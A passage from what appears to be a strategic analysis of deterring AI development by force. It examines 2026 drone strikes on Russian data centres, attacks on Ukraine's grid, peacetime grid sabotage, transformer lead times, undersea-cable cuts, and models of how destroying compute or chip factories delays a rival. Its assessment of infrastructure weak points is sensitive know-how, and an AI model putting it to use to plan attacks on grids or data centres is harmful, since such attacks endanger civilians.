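Three days after the third strike on Yandex, drones hit Sberbank's data centre at Balakovo, the biggest in Russia according to KSL's Reuters report *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*. Sberbank's deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, confirmed the attack and said that all the bank's systems were working normally. Some Russian commentators concluded that Sberbank had protected its sites better than Yandex, and one military blogger called this a great example of what a business owner could do.

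There are simpler explanations. Ukraine hit one Sberbank site and three of Yandex's, and Yandex's drills assumed that it could manage without one. The Council on Foreign Relations also describes the Balakovo centre as still under construction, so a strike there could not interrupt much. The large supercomputer that Russian state media expected it to house was not due to start work until 2027, and Sberbank's most advanced working supercomputer is in Moscow.

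Sberbank also had a reason to play down any damage, because a decree that President Putin issued in August allows the Russian state to take over the administration of poorly protected facilities. The bank may have told the truth about its services, since KSL found no reports of disruption there, unlike at Yandex. But the bank's account covers only banking and other services on the day of the attack, not how much the strike will delay the supercomputer.

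### The effect on Russian AI

According to early reports, the strikes would seriously harm Russian AI. Mikhail Klimarev, head of the activist group Internet Protection Society, told the Associated Press that they set Russia "far behind in the AI race". The three Yandex sites had housed all three of the company's supercomputers, which run on Nvidia A100 chips, a model from 2020. Sanctions prevent Russia from buying such chips openly, so Klimarev thought replacing them through intermediaries could be slow and expensive.

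On 26 October Yandex said that the attacks had not damaged its three supercomputers and that it had moved them all out of their old buildings, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). It was then setting them up at new sites, where they would go on training its language models. The move was possible partly because the machines work independently and do not have to be next to one another.

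Eighteen days passed between the first strike and that announcement. Of the five conditions set out earlier, the case bears most directly on timely escape, because an attacker that damages a building without destroying the chips may give the owner time to remove them. The machines still lost some working time during the move, and Yandex did not say how much. A campus with hundreds of thousands of chips, liquid cooling and its own power plant would be far harder to move than three ageing supercomputers.

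How much any delay matters depends on how far behind Russia already was. Sberbank put the gap between Russian companies and the leaders in the United States and China at up to nine months, but a Kremlin-aligned university cited by the Council on Foreign Relations put it at as much as three to five years. Sberbank sells GigaChat, one of the two main Russian AI models, so it has an interest in making the gap look small.

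If the strikes had stopped all Russian training for six months, they would have widened a nine-month gap by two-thirds but a four-year gap by only an eighth. The delay was probably shorter than six months, since Yandex's supercomputers survived. The Council on Foreign Relations expected the attacks to have a minimal effect on the global race because Russia was far behind the leaders. Russia's main problem is getting chips at all. Nine days before the first Yandex site was hit, Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, called this the biggest reason for the country's lag.

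The sites were also small by the standards of frontier AI. Fire Point, which made the drones used at Kaluga, said the data centre there was Yandex's largest, with a design capacity of 63 MW. If that is right, Yandex's six main sites together have at most 378 MW, less than a third of the IT power of Colossus 2 in Memphis. No site that Iran, Russia or Ukraine hit in 2026 is known to have been training a frontier model, so there is no known example of how long a strike would delay such training.

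### Reach and will

Iran and Ukraine both showed that a weaker country can strike a stronger one's data centres, or those of its companies. Ukraine did so inside Russia, which has nuclear weapons. The analyst Nick Reiners told the Associated Press that Russia has too few air defences to cover such a large country. Iran hit data centres owned by American companies in neighbouring countries. No country has yet attacked a data centre in the United States or China, so it remains unclear whether anyone could do the same to the biggest AI campuses.

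States have been surprisingly willing to attack data centres. Wildeford and Delaney had argued in 2025 that people regarded bombing a data centre as outrageous, and several outlets described Iran's strikes in March as the first of their kind. By October, Russia and Ukraine had carried out similar attacks and publicly defended them. Russia's nuclear weapons did not stop Ukraine from striking five data centres in eleven days. Russia's known response was conventional, with its digital ministry opening talks with the armed forces about protecting such sites.

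But Ukraine had been fighting Russia for four and a half years, and Russian missiles were already hitting its power stations and cities. Iran was under American and Israeli bombardment. In the earlier example, Belmar's president hesitated to bomb Astria's campuses mainly because she might start a nuclear war. A leader whose country is already at war may add little to the danger by striking one more target. The strikes of 2026 therefore make it more believable that a country would attack data centres during a war, but they hardly change the odds that China or the United States would start a war by attacking them.

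The motives were different too. Iran cited Amazon's support for the American military, Russia cited Ukrainian intelligence, and Ukraine said it was answering Russia's attacks on its own data centres. Reuters wrote that Ukraine's choice of targets appeared to be aimed at Moscow's AI ambitions. Even if it was, Russia was well behind in AI, whereas MAIM depends on countries being willing to attack the leader.

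## Attacks on power grids and undersea cables

An enemy who can't hit a data centre might still stop it by attacking the power grid or undersea cables it depends on. Chips need constant electricity, and users in other countries reach them through the cables. Attacks on either leave the chips intact, so the owner can resume work as soon as the power or connection is restored. Such attacks give a rival more leverage when repairs take longer and the owner has fewer backups.

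### What Russia did to Ukraine's grid

Russia had attacked Ukraine's energy system nearly 6,000 times by February 2026, according to *Racing against the next winter* (2026) from OSW, a research institute in Warsaw. The International Energy Agency's *Ukraine's Energy Security* (2025) tracks how much dispatchable capacity the country had left, which is capacity from power stations that operators can turn up or down to meet demand.

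| Time | Capacity (GW) |
|---|---|
| Before 2022 | 38 |
| After the first year of war | 19 |
| After the attacks of spring 2024 | 12 |
| Before the winter of 2024–25 | 15 |
| Expected before the winter of 2025–26 | 17.6 |

Ukraine lost half its generating capacity in the first year, partly because Russia occupied some of the power stations. Engineers then rebuilt nearly half of what was left after the 2024 attacks. But OSW estimates that Russia damaged or destroyed about 9 GW over the following winter. *Ukraine* (2026), a paper on repair needs dated 15 January, put the damage since October at 8.5 GW. Crews had restored 3.6 GW by then, but Russia had already hit some of the repaired plants again.

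In August 2026 Ukraine's energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, said Russia had destroyed or damaged more than 80 percent of the country's generating capacity, which had fallen from 54.5 GW to as little as 12 GW. bne IntelliNews' *Russia will try and destroy the rest of Ukraine's power generation capacity* reported the figures. Shmyhal's starting figure of 54.5 GW is higher than the IEA's, probably because it includes wind and solar farms.

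The attacks left households with scheduled power cuts of up to 18 hours a day in October and November 2025, according to UN News (2025). Some outages that winter lasted more than 24 hours. In January, millions of people had electricity for only a few hours a day, the UN reported. By mid-March, some days had no restrictions, but the attacks intensified again in the autumn. In November, Mukhina (2026) reported in *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv* that almost 700,000 families across the country had no power and that repairs around the capital were taking four days.

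With 18 hours of cuts a day, an AI campus that relied entirely on such a grid could work for only six, so a 100-day training run would take 400 days. That delay would be long enough to erase most leads in AI.

But Russia has never shut down the whole system. Its strikes have largely spared nuclear plants, which account for about half of Ukraine's capacity, and imports from neighbouring countries covered about 20 percent of consumption during the winter. OSW adds that most drones carry too little explosive to destroy a large facility, so engineers can usually repair the damage within a day. Missiles do much more damage, and in February they destroyed one of Kyiv's combined heat and power plants.

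An attacker has to strike a power station repeatedly because the defender can rebuild it. Russia destroyed the Trypilska power station in spring 2024, Ukraine rebuilt it, and 19 drones severely damaged it again in September 2025. A single wave of strikes would have given Russia a much smaller advantage than the whole campaign did.

Attacks on a power grid can cause shortages even in a country that generates enough electricity. In November, President Zelensky said that Ukraine generated more electricity than it used but still had serious shortages because of Russian strikes, according to the state news agency Ukrinform (2026). A few days earlier, damage to other infrastructure had forced nuclear plants to reduce their output. A data center campus beside a working nuclear plant might have plenty of power while one in another region had none.

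A government with a badly damaged grid would also have to decide who gets the remaining electricity. Colossus 2, the largest AI campus, would use roughly 1.5 GW, including cooling and other overheads, which is an eighth of the capacity Ukraine had left in 2024. Judging by the IEA's figures for household use, the same amount would supply about 4.5 million Ukrainian homes. A government that believed its survival depended on AI might still keep the campus running, but voters without power would probably object.

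A rival could not easily do to the American grid what Russia has done to Ukraine's. Ukraine's pre-war dispatchable capacity was slightly more than the 30 GW that Epoch AI expected American AI data centres alone to need by late 2027. Russia fired 300 missiles and more than 7,000 drones at the facilities of Ukraine's transmission operator in less than two months at the start of 2026. An attack on the American grid at anything like that rate would be a full-scale war, and the attacker would have to expect an American response on the same scale.

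Attacking a power grid would also harm far more people than attacking an isolated data centre. The UN's *Attacks against Ukraine's energy infrastructure* describes homes without heating or hot water for weeks in temperatures below −20°C, and concludes that the attacks appear to have violated fundamental principles of international humanitarian law. A threat to cut off a whole region's electricity would be hard to believe from any government that cared about civilian deaths, the same concern that leads MAIM's proponents to want data centres far from cities.

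### Sabotage in peacetime

Small groups have also attacked power grids in countries at peace. Three cases give an idea of the scale.

| Attack | Damage | Customers who lost power | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf, California, April 2013 | 17 transformers | Very few | 27 days |
| Moore County, North Carolina, December 2022 | Two substations | About 45,000 | Four days |
| Berlin, January 2026 | High-voltage cables | About 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses | Four days, for a temporary repair |

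Metcalf, near San Jose, helps supply Silicon Valley. The attackers caused about $15 million of damage, but operators brought in power from elsewhere and avoided a large blackout. Moore County and south-west Berlin had fewer alternative routes for electricity, so less damage to equipment caused much more disruption.

The Berlin blackout was the city's longest since 1945, according to OSW's *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* (2026). Stromnetz Berlin's *Power supply restored to more households and businesses* (2026) reported that about 24,700 households and 1,120 businesses still had no power three days after the fire. DW (2026) reported that a far-left organisation called the Volcano Group claimed responsibility, saying it was targeting "the fossil fuel economy", and that federal prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation.

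These attackers were willing and able to cut off power to tens of thousands of people, but they could not keep it off for long. Even without backup power, an AI developer that lost four days of a 100-day training run would finish only about 4 percent later than planned, plus restart time. It could sue the power company or hire guards, and it would have no reason to abandon a bid for dominance.

### How long a new transformer takes

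An outage could last much longer if an attack destroyed large transformers, because manufacturers usually build them to order. Power travels long distances at very high voltage, and a data centre needs transformers to lower the voltage to a level its equipment can use.

Typical waits for transformers have grown in four years from about six months to more than two years, according to Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*. Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* reports average waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect power stations to the grid, based on a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in the second quarter of 2025. Some orders take more than three years, according to Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* (2026), and pv magazine (2026) reports waits of up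 to four years for the highest-capacity units.

If a campus did have to wait 128 weeks, almost two and a half years, for new transformers, the delay would be about five times the six months that experts expected Yandex to need to replace its bombed equipment. Destroying transformers would then delay an owner longer than destroying servers.

Most of the wait is time spent in a queue, however, and a rich owner may be able to skip ahead. Yury Dvorkin of Johns Hopkins University, who led a study of the shortage, expects manufacturers to supply "whoever can pay the highest premium" first. A company building several campuses could also divert equipment from an unfinished one. Engineers can sometimes repair damaged transformers, as they did at Metcalf, where damage to 17 transformers put the substation out of use for 27 days rather than two years.

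Some people in the industry doubt that there is a transformer shortage. Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, told Power Magazine that he could deliver a standard substation unit within 12 to 14 months of the customer approving the drawings. He blames utilities for buying only from familiar manufacturers. Tarver has a business interest in saying so, and a standard unit may not suit a giant campus. Even 12 months would be a long time to leave billions of dollars' worth of chips idle.

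If an enemy destroyed many transformers at once, an owner's options would shrink quickly because everyone affected would need replacements at the same time. Without accounting for an attack, the Johns Hopkins researchers forecast that the United States will be almost 15 percent short of transformers over the next four years if demand stays high. A serious trade disruption would raise the shortfall to about 25 percent. Data centres could account for as much as two-thirds of the expected gap in grid equipment.

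The transformer shortage may ease as new factories open. Manufacturers have committed nearly $2 billion to North American production since 2023. Siemens Energy plans to begin making large transformers in North Carolina in early 2027, and Hitachi Energy expects its Virginia plant to become the country's largest by 2028. But only one American mill produces the special steel for transformer cores, so new factories may not shorten waits.

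### Campuses that make their own electricity

Most data center owners prepare for grid failures, usually because of storms and equipment faults. Batteries take over at once and keep the chips running while generators start. Batteries could in principle power an AI campus for longer, but it uses so much energy that even a large installation would run down quickly. Ukraine's first large battery complex, which opened in September 2025, can store 400 megawatt-hours at six sites. That is enough to supply 600,000 homes for two hours or a one-gigawatt campus for 24 minutes.

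Diesel generators can run as long as fuel arrives. A generator produces about 4 kilowatt-hours from a litre of diesel, so a one-gigawatt campus would burn around 250,000 litres an hour, or 6 million a day, enough to fill about 200 large road tankers. Hospitals and water companies would compete for the same fuel. In Ukraine, wider use of generators probably explains why fuel imports in February 2026 were almost 50 percent higher than a year earlier.

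Diesel is therefore useful for an outage of a few days, such as the one in Berlin, but it would be poorly suited to finishing a training run. For a longer outage, an owner needs its own power station, such as the gas turbines that Elon Musk's AI company installed in Memphis. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes how the oil company Chevron ordered seven large turbines about two years before it signed a 20-year agreement to sell their electricity to Microsoft. An owner that decided to leave the grid only after an attack would have to join the queue for turbines too.

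A campus with its own turbines can keep running when a transmission line fails hundreds of kilometres away, but it depends on gas. An efficient gas plant turns about half the energy in its fuel into electricity, so generating one gigawatt takes about 4.6 million cubic metres of gas a day. This is nearly a tenth of Ukraine's average daily gas production in 2025. Few owners could store more than a small reserve on site.

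Russia has also attacked Ukraine's gas system. OSW reports that strikes temporarily cut output by 40 percent in February 2025 and by 40 to 60 percent in early October. Production for the whole year fell by only about 7 percent because crews repaired much of the damage. Imports helped fill the gap. Judging by this record, attacks on gas supplies can cause sharp but short-lived shortages.

The gas network can also fail together with the grid. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, more than 4.5 million people lost electricity. Federal regulators found that gas production had dropped partly because wells and processing plants froze and partly because they lost power. Power stations then had less gas to burn. An owner who moves from grid electricity to pipeline gas has a second supply that may fail in the same week as the grid.

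Solar panels and large batteries would avoid both. By Forethought's estimates, a one-gigawatt site with its own solar power would cost $5.7 billion more over five years if it used large batteries instead of gas. A state that expects war might accept the extra cost, but a company that wants the best model a few months before its competitors may not. The panels would also cover a large area, and an enemy who could reach the site could bomb them as easily as the data centre.

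The safest arrangement is probably a grid connection and a private power station, each able to run most of the campus. An attacker would then have to disable both and keep them disabled. Attacks on electricity are a weak threat to a well-prepared American campus in peacetime. They could still delay a project by months if its owner had only one source of power or was already at war with a neighbour that had thousands of missiles.

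### How often undersea cables break

Undersea cables carry about 99 percent of the internet traffic that travels between countries by sea or satellite. The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, counts 150 to 200 cable faults a year. Fishing gear and ships' anchors cause most of them. Operators lease space on several cables and move traffic from a broken one to the others, usually before customers notice.

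This background makes sabotage hard to identify. Since 2023, ships have cut several groups of cables in places where governments had reason to suspect Russia, China or Yemen's Houthi movement. The table lists the main cases.

| Incident | What broke | Repair | Findings on intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matsu islands, Taiwan, February 2023 | Both data cables to Taiwan | About 50 days | Taiwan blamed two Chinese ships but had no proof of intent |
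| Gulf of Finland, October 2023 | A gas pipeline and nearby data cables | Six months for the pipeline | China blamed a storm; Hong Kong later charged the captain |
| Red Sea, February 2024 | Three data cables | About five months for the first | Probably the anchor of a ship that the Houthis had attacked |
| Baltic, November 2024 | Finland–Germany and Sweden–Lithuania data cables | Within two weeks | Swedish investigators could not tell |
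| Gulf of Finland, December 2024 | A power cable and four data cables | Weeks for data; six months for power | A Helsinki court ruled that it had no jurisdiction |
| Latvia–Sweden, January 2025 | One data cable | About a month | A Swedish prosecutor ruled out sabotage |
| Penghu islands, Taiwan, February 2025 | One data cable | Traffic moved to other cables | A court jailed the Chinese captain for three years |
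| Red Sea, September 2025 | Several data cables near Jeddah | Operators expected weeks | Experts suspected a commercial ship's anchor |

Only the Penghu case ended with a court finding that someone had broken a cable on purpose. In the December 2024 case, Finnish prosecutors charged the captain and two officers of the *Eagle S*, a tanker carrying Russian oil. The Helsinki District Court dismissed the charges in October 2025 because the damage had happened outside Finland's territorial waters. It therefore did not rule on whether the crew had caused the damage deliberately.

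Such doubt helps a saboteur avoid punishment, but it also makes cutting a cable a poor warning, like other covert sabotage. Astria might blame a careless fishing crew unless Belmar cut several cables at once or admitted what it had done, and Belmar would then no longer be hard to identify.

### What happened to the traffic

The Baltic cuts barely affected ordinary users. The Sweden–Lithuania cable had carried about a third of Lithuania's internet capacity, but operators rerouted the traffic. The power cable was a bigger loss because it was one of only two between Finland and Estonia. The Baltic states could import less electricity during its six-month repair, just as they were preparing to disconnect from the Russian grid.

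One Hong Kong operator estimated that the Red Sea cable cuts of 2024 affected about a quarter of the traffic between Asia and Europe on that route. Companies rerouted data around Africa or through other parts of Asia. Repairs were slow mainly because ships needed permission to work in Yemeni waters, where two rival governments claimed authority and the Houthis were firing at passing vessels.

The cable cuts of September 2025 are the closest thing to a test of how broken cables affect cloud computing. Microsoft warned Azure customers that traffic through the Middle East might be slower, and sent data by other routes. Azure's data centres kept working. A slightly slower connection would inconvenience a bank in Karachi but wouldn't stop a model from training in Wisconsin.

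The disruption was much worse in Matsu, a group of small islands near the Chinese coast with more than 13,000 residents and only two cables to Taiwan. Both cables broke within a week, leaving a microwave radio link that could carry only a fraction of the usual traffic. Residents struggled to send even simple messages until a ship repaired the first cable at the end of March. In January 2022, a volcanic eruption similarly severed Tonga's only international cable, and it took five weeks to restore the main island's cable connection.

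Most of the difference comes from the number of alternative routes. Suppose each cable to a country carries an equal share of its traffic and normally runs at half capacity. A country with ten cables could lose five and still carry all its traffic, a country with two could lose one, and a country with one could lose none. Satellites can replace some of the lost capacity, but they carry far less than a modern cable.

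### Iran's threat to the Gulf

In October 2026 two Iranian security officials told Reuters that Iran had detailed plans to attack undersea cables in the Gulf if the United States and Israel attacked it again. One of them said Iran would also try to prevent repairs. A senior officer in the Revolutionary Guards said that it could target seven major cables beneath the Strait of Hormuz. The Straits Times carried the report as *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026).

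Cutting the cables in the strait would have little effect on the world as a whole. Alan Mauldin of the research firm TeleGeography said that less than 1 percent of international bandwidth passes through it. The Red Sea carries more, about 3 percent of international demand and around 10 percent of traffic between regions, but Iran had not publicly threatened cables there. Israel would be largely unaffected by cuts in the Gulf because its cables run through the Mediterranean, according to Ynet's *Iran plans to cut Gulf internet cables and block repairs* (2026).

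The danger is much greater for the Gulf states. Ynet reported that outages could last for months, and the region's governments have spent heavily on data centres that they hope will serve foreign customers. Land cables offer another route for data, and Microsoft plans to spend more than $400 million on land and sea connections across the Middle East by 2030.

Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute thinks Iran made the threat so that Gulf governments and American executives would press President Trump not to resume the war. If so, Iran was practicing deterrence by punishment by threatening digital infrastructure. But it was trying to prevent an attack on itself, not to make anyone stop training a model, and the states with the most to lose are customers and hosts of American AI companies, not their rivals.

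### Who could do without the cables

A company does not need undersea cables to train a model in the United States. Microsoft and Google have linked distant American sites for training, but those connections run over land. The engineers who supervise the work are mostly in the same country, and the training data is on site before the run begins.

Even an overseas campus could finish training a model if its owner had staff there. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 4 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. If every cable to the Gulf failed, someone could fly home with the finished model. The owner would have more trouble if it had split one training run between continents, because the sites could no longer exchange updates.

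Inference is more exposed because users may be anywhere. An American company that lost its connections to Europe and Asia would lose revenue, and its customers there would lose the model services they relied on. The company could still serve North America, and it could use the idle chips for research, which might speed up its next model if the interruption were long.

Cable cuts could do more to restrain an owner already using AI against other countries. If Astria were running cyberattacks on Belmar from its own data centres, Belmar might be safer with fewer connections to the outside world. But Belmar could get much the same protection by blocking traffic at its borders, and it could then reconnect once the danger had passed without waiting for a ship to repair the cables.

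Attacks on undersea cables are a weaker check on a leading AI power than attacks on its electricity supply. Cutting the cables would mainly hurt countries that rent their AI from abroad, especially small states and islands with few other connections, while the leading power would continue training its models on land.

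## How long destroying computing would delay a rival

A campus that loses its electricity or cables still has its chips, but if the chips burn, the owner has to replace them. How long that takes depends on how many it lost and how fast new ones arrive. Epoch AI estimates that the compute added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a similar figure, 2.6-fold, for annual growth in compute capacity.

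### A worked example

Suppose Astria has 100 units of compute and plans to multiply that by 2.5 each year, but Belmar destroys 90 percent of it. If every chip Astria has ordered still arrives on time, Astria will stay 90 units below its plan. It will be back at 100 units when the plan would have reached 190, which takes ln 1.9 / ln 2.5 ≈ 0.70 years, or about eight months.

If the model that would make Astria dominant needs 1,000 units, Astria would originally have had enough after 30 months. Because Belmar destroyed nine-tenths of its chips, Astria has to wait until its original plan would have reached 1,090 units, which is only five weeks later. The delay is short because most of the chips Astria needed did not exist yet when Belmar attacked.

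Belmar gains much more if Astria's growth depends on the computing that survives, as it might if a company pays for new chips with the money it earns from the old ones. Astria then has to grow from 10 units back to 100 at the same 2.5-fold annual rate. This takes ln 10 / ln 2.5 ≈ 2.5 years and delays every later goal by the same amount.

Suppose a strike destroys a share d of the computing stock, the stock grows by a factor of g each year, and the goal is k times the stock before the strike. The delay in years is ln(1 + d/k) / ln g if deliveries continue, and ln(1/(1 − d)) / ln g if growth depends on the surviving stock. The table uses g = 2.5.

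| Share destroyed | Time to regain the old stock if deliveries continue | Delay in reaching ten times the old stock if deliveries continue | Delay in reaching any goal if growth depends on survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 months | 3 weeks | 9 months |
| 90% | 8 months | 5 weeks | 30 months |
| 99% | 9 months | 5 weeks | 60 months |

When deliveries continue, a strike delays a project more if the project is nearly finished. If Astria needed only twice its old stock, losing 90 percent would delay it by five months instead of five weeks.

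Most real owners would fall between the two cases. New chips need a building and a power supply, and a strike may have destroyed both. But a large company usually has other campuses under construction, and little of the computing it loses is very old. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* notes that the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of all AI compute. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, they make up 84 percent of it (1 − 1/2.5²).

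### The 2026 delay model

*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, a quantitative model from 2026, extends this kind of calculation to include chip factories, better software and the victim's response. It measures progress in "effective compute", the number of operations multiplied by the gain from better methods. If a new method gets the same result with half as many operations, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute.

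The model first sets the effective compute that a country would need for two milestones: AI that is better than people at AI research, and superintelligence. Both milestones come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. For the world's chip stock, the model uses AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which projected growth of 2.25-fold a year, reaching the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027.

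The author then uses Epoch AI's data to help divide these chips between countries and sites. China starts with about 14 percent, which the author lowers to 9 percent by the date of the strike, assuming that China will have lost some access to foreign chips. The last input is an estimate of how quickly software improves. Software progress also depends on compute, because researchers need chips to test their ideas and, increasingly, to run AI systems that do part of the research.

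The delay from a strike is the extra time the country needs to reach a milestone once the destroyed chips are subtracted from the forecast. The forecast looks sound so far. Working back from 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, at 2.25-fold growth a year, gives about 20 million at the end of 2025, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of the actual stock. Growth has since been slightly faster, which would make the delays a little shorter.

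| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centres only | 50 to 90 percent of existing compute | Very little delay |
| Minimal, chip supply only | Factories that make and package advanced chips | Peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
| Medium | Data centres and chip supply together | Similar peak delay, but later attacks remain effective |
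| Maximal | Both, followed by 90 percent of new compute every month | Longest delay |

None of these attacks would delay superintelligence by more than three years if carried out in the last year before it. The author roughly estimates that extensive attacks would cause a delay of one to five years. Even a delay of that length would require destroying several dozen sites in a nuclear-armed country. The author considers this almost infeasible for China, which would have to hit more sites than the United States would, and much farther from home.

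The author concludes that strikes on compute can delay superintelligence but not prevent it, and that nobody should rely on them to maintain a standoff indefinitely. But the threat of a strike can still restrain an owner if the delay would be at least as long as the owner's lead. The United States and China are probably only months apart, so a one-year delay could erase an American lead if China's own programme continued undisturbed. China's programme would probably suffer too, because the United States could respond with a similar strike and China has much less compute to begin with.

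### Pooling the chips that survive

A government could take over its country's surviving compute and give it to the leading developer without waiting for new chips. In the model, that developer receives nine-tenths of the surviving compute and of everything built afterwards, and uses all of it for research and training. This almost eliminates the delay from the medium strike.

Figures from the end of 2025 show how pooling the surviving compute could offset an attack's effect on a leading developer. If the United States had 72 percent of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, it had about 14.4 million. A strike that destroyed 90 percent of them would have left 1.44 million. If the government had chosen OpenAI as its leading developer and given it nine-tenths of the remainder, OpenAI would have had about 1.3 million for research and training. That is more than the roughly 0.9 million it was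 using for that work before the attack, which was half of its total of about 1.7 million.

The calculation understates how hard it would be for the victim to recover. The surviving chips would mostly be in smaller, more scattered sites, and engineers would have to adapt OpenAI's software to chips that Google and Amazon designed for their own use. Banks, hospitals and hundreds of millions of users would lose AI services they relied on. A government might accept this in a war, but the switch would take months to organise.

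Pooling also works only while the leader uses a small part of the national total. Epoch AI expects the top labs may take a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years. If OpenAI already used half of the 14.4 million, a strike that left it with 1.3 million even after pooling would be a severe loss.

An attack on the chip supply alone could backfire. In one scenario, China blockades Taiwan to slow American AI, and the American government responds by pooling the country's compute. The existing data centres would be undamaged, so the leading American developer might end up with more chips than if China had done nothing.

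### Why chip factories matter early and less later

Most of the chips that will exist in two or three years have not been made yet, and the most advanced ones come from a few factories. Stopping production can therefore remove far more future compute than destroying today's data centres. The author estimates that losing these factories would probably cut future compute by more than 90 percent for years.

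New chip factories take years to build. TSMC announced its first plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there only at the end of 2024, even with its Taiwanese factories intact and its engineers available to help. A country that replaced TSMC's chip plants would also need packaging factories and a supply of high-bandwidth memory. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, these two limited AI chip production in 2025, while the supply of processor dies did not.

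Stopping chip production delays a project less the closer the project is to its goal. Suppose Astria's chip stock grows 2.5-fold a year and better software triples what each chip can do every year, so its effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year. If chip production stops, only the software keeps improving. A goal that was three years away would then take five and a half years (3 × ln 7.5 / ln 3), a delay of two and a half years. A goal that was three months away would be delayed by only two and a half months, because Astria already has most of the chips it needs. In practice both delays would be somewhat longer, since software would improve more slowly without new chips for experiments.

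A rival's threat against chip factories is strongest years before anyone can show that a project is dangerous, but few governments would risk a war over the project at that stage. By the time the evidence is clear, the chips are already in data centres, and the rival must threaten those instead.

China has another reason to leave Taiwan's factories alone. TSMC mainly supplies American companies, but it also makes the Nvidia chips that China imports or smuggles in. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises research that found China more exposed than the United States to disruption of the semiconductor supply chain. China might therefore lose more than it gained by destroying the factories, even though the United States would lose more chips in total.

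### Whether the victim would pay to rebuild

The model assumes that the victim sticks to its original construction plans, however much that costs. Its author admits that strikes would frighten private investors and insurers, and says the results apply to a government determined to continue the AI race regardless.

For a private company, the assumption is doubtful. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Spending on that scale depends on customers and investors. A company that lost most of its compute would have little left to sell, and it would have to persuade lenders to pay for another campus that an enemy might bomb. Its recovery would be closer to the slow case in the worked example, where growth depends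 on what survived.

Amazon could rebuild from its other income, and a government could rebuild from taxes. But Epoch AI puts the world's spending on AI infrastructure at close to $1 trillion a year, about as much as the United States spends on its armed forces. Even a rich government would struggle to replace all of that investment for long. It would more likely pay for a few campuses for its chosen developer, which is another reason to expect pooling.

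Strikes are therefore likely to delay a company for longer than a state. They might also turn a company's project into a state one. The author thinks a major attack would probably lead the victim's government to take control of the company's surviving compute, and that government could then pay for the rebuilding more easily.

### How much progress still depends on massed compute

The model's other main assumption is that algorithms improve quickly. After a strike, researchers would still know what they had learned, and if software improved fast enough, a country left with a tenth of its chips could get back on its original schedule by using them more efficiently.

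Recent disclosures support the assumption. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most 2026 Claude training runs used under 10^26 operations each, which Kaplan attributes to rapid algorithmic progress. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks that as research becomes more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding that number. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because running experiments, reinforcement learning and generating synthetic training data all use so much of it.

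A developer can therefore still complete a final training run after a strike that cripples the research behind it. Anthropic was using about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and a 90 percent loss would have left it with 120,000. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 32,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^26 operations in three months, so Anthropic could have done three such runs at once. It could have repeated a known method, but it would have had far fewer chips to develop the next one and almost none to serve its customers.

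Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Losing 90 percent of its computing at that point would have returned OpenAI to roughly the amount it had in the spring of 2024. But it would have kept its improved methods, and probably copies of its latest models' weights, so its models would not have fallen back to the standard of 2024.

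The largest Claude models may still have needed more than 10^26 operations to train. One user in the discussion backslashN started gave the example of a model that took 3 × 10^26. If new methods made training three times as efficient, matching that model would still take 10^26 operations, and improving on it would take more.

Some software improvements also work best with a lot of compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, drawing on research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, discusses how the transformer, the design modern language models use, replaced the older LSTM. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run. The delay model assumes that each improvement is equally useful at every scale. If many future improvements resemble the transformer, an owner left with a tenth of its chips would also lose part of the benefit of those improvements,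 and the delay would be longer than the model estimates.

Research on better algorithms depends on chips. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that better algorithms account for 60 to 80 percent of AI progress, and lists compute for experiments as one of the inputs. A strike would slow work on algorithms by limiting experiments, and would slow the rest of AI progress by limiting the size of training runs. The effect on algorithms will probably grow as AI systems do more of the research, because a developer that loses chips will be able to run fewer of those systems.

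Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years, a rule of thumb that avoids most of these assumptions. Destroying 90 percent of a country's compute is a tenfold reduction, so by this rule it would set the country back one to two years if the loss were permanent, and less if the country rebuilt. This is fairly close to the more elaborate model's result, although the rule describes two countries developing AI in peacetime.

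All these estimates are uncertain, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists how long it takes to build chips, data centres and advanced models as an open research question. Barnett and Scher consider the potential for sabotage high while frontier training needs many thousands of chips. Even a 10^26-operation run needs tens of thousands, so by that standard compute is still vulnerable. But the Inner Mongolian site that Epoch AI studied, with 81,000 H100-equivalents, could do two such runs at once, and it is tiny compared with Colossus 2. As more sites the size of the Inner Mongolian one appear, destroying the few largest campuses will do less to stop a determined developer.

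### What attacks on nuclear programmes delayed

No one has yet tried to stop a frontier AI project by force, but states have attacked nuclear programmes several times, and historians and inspectors have had years to study some of the results.

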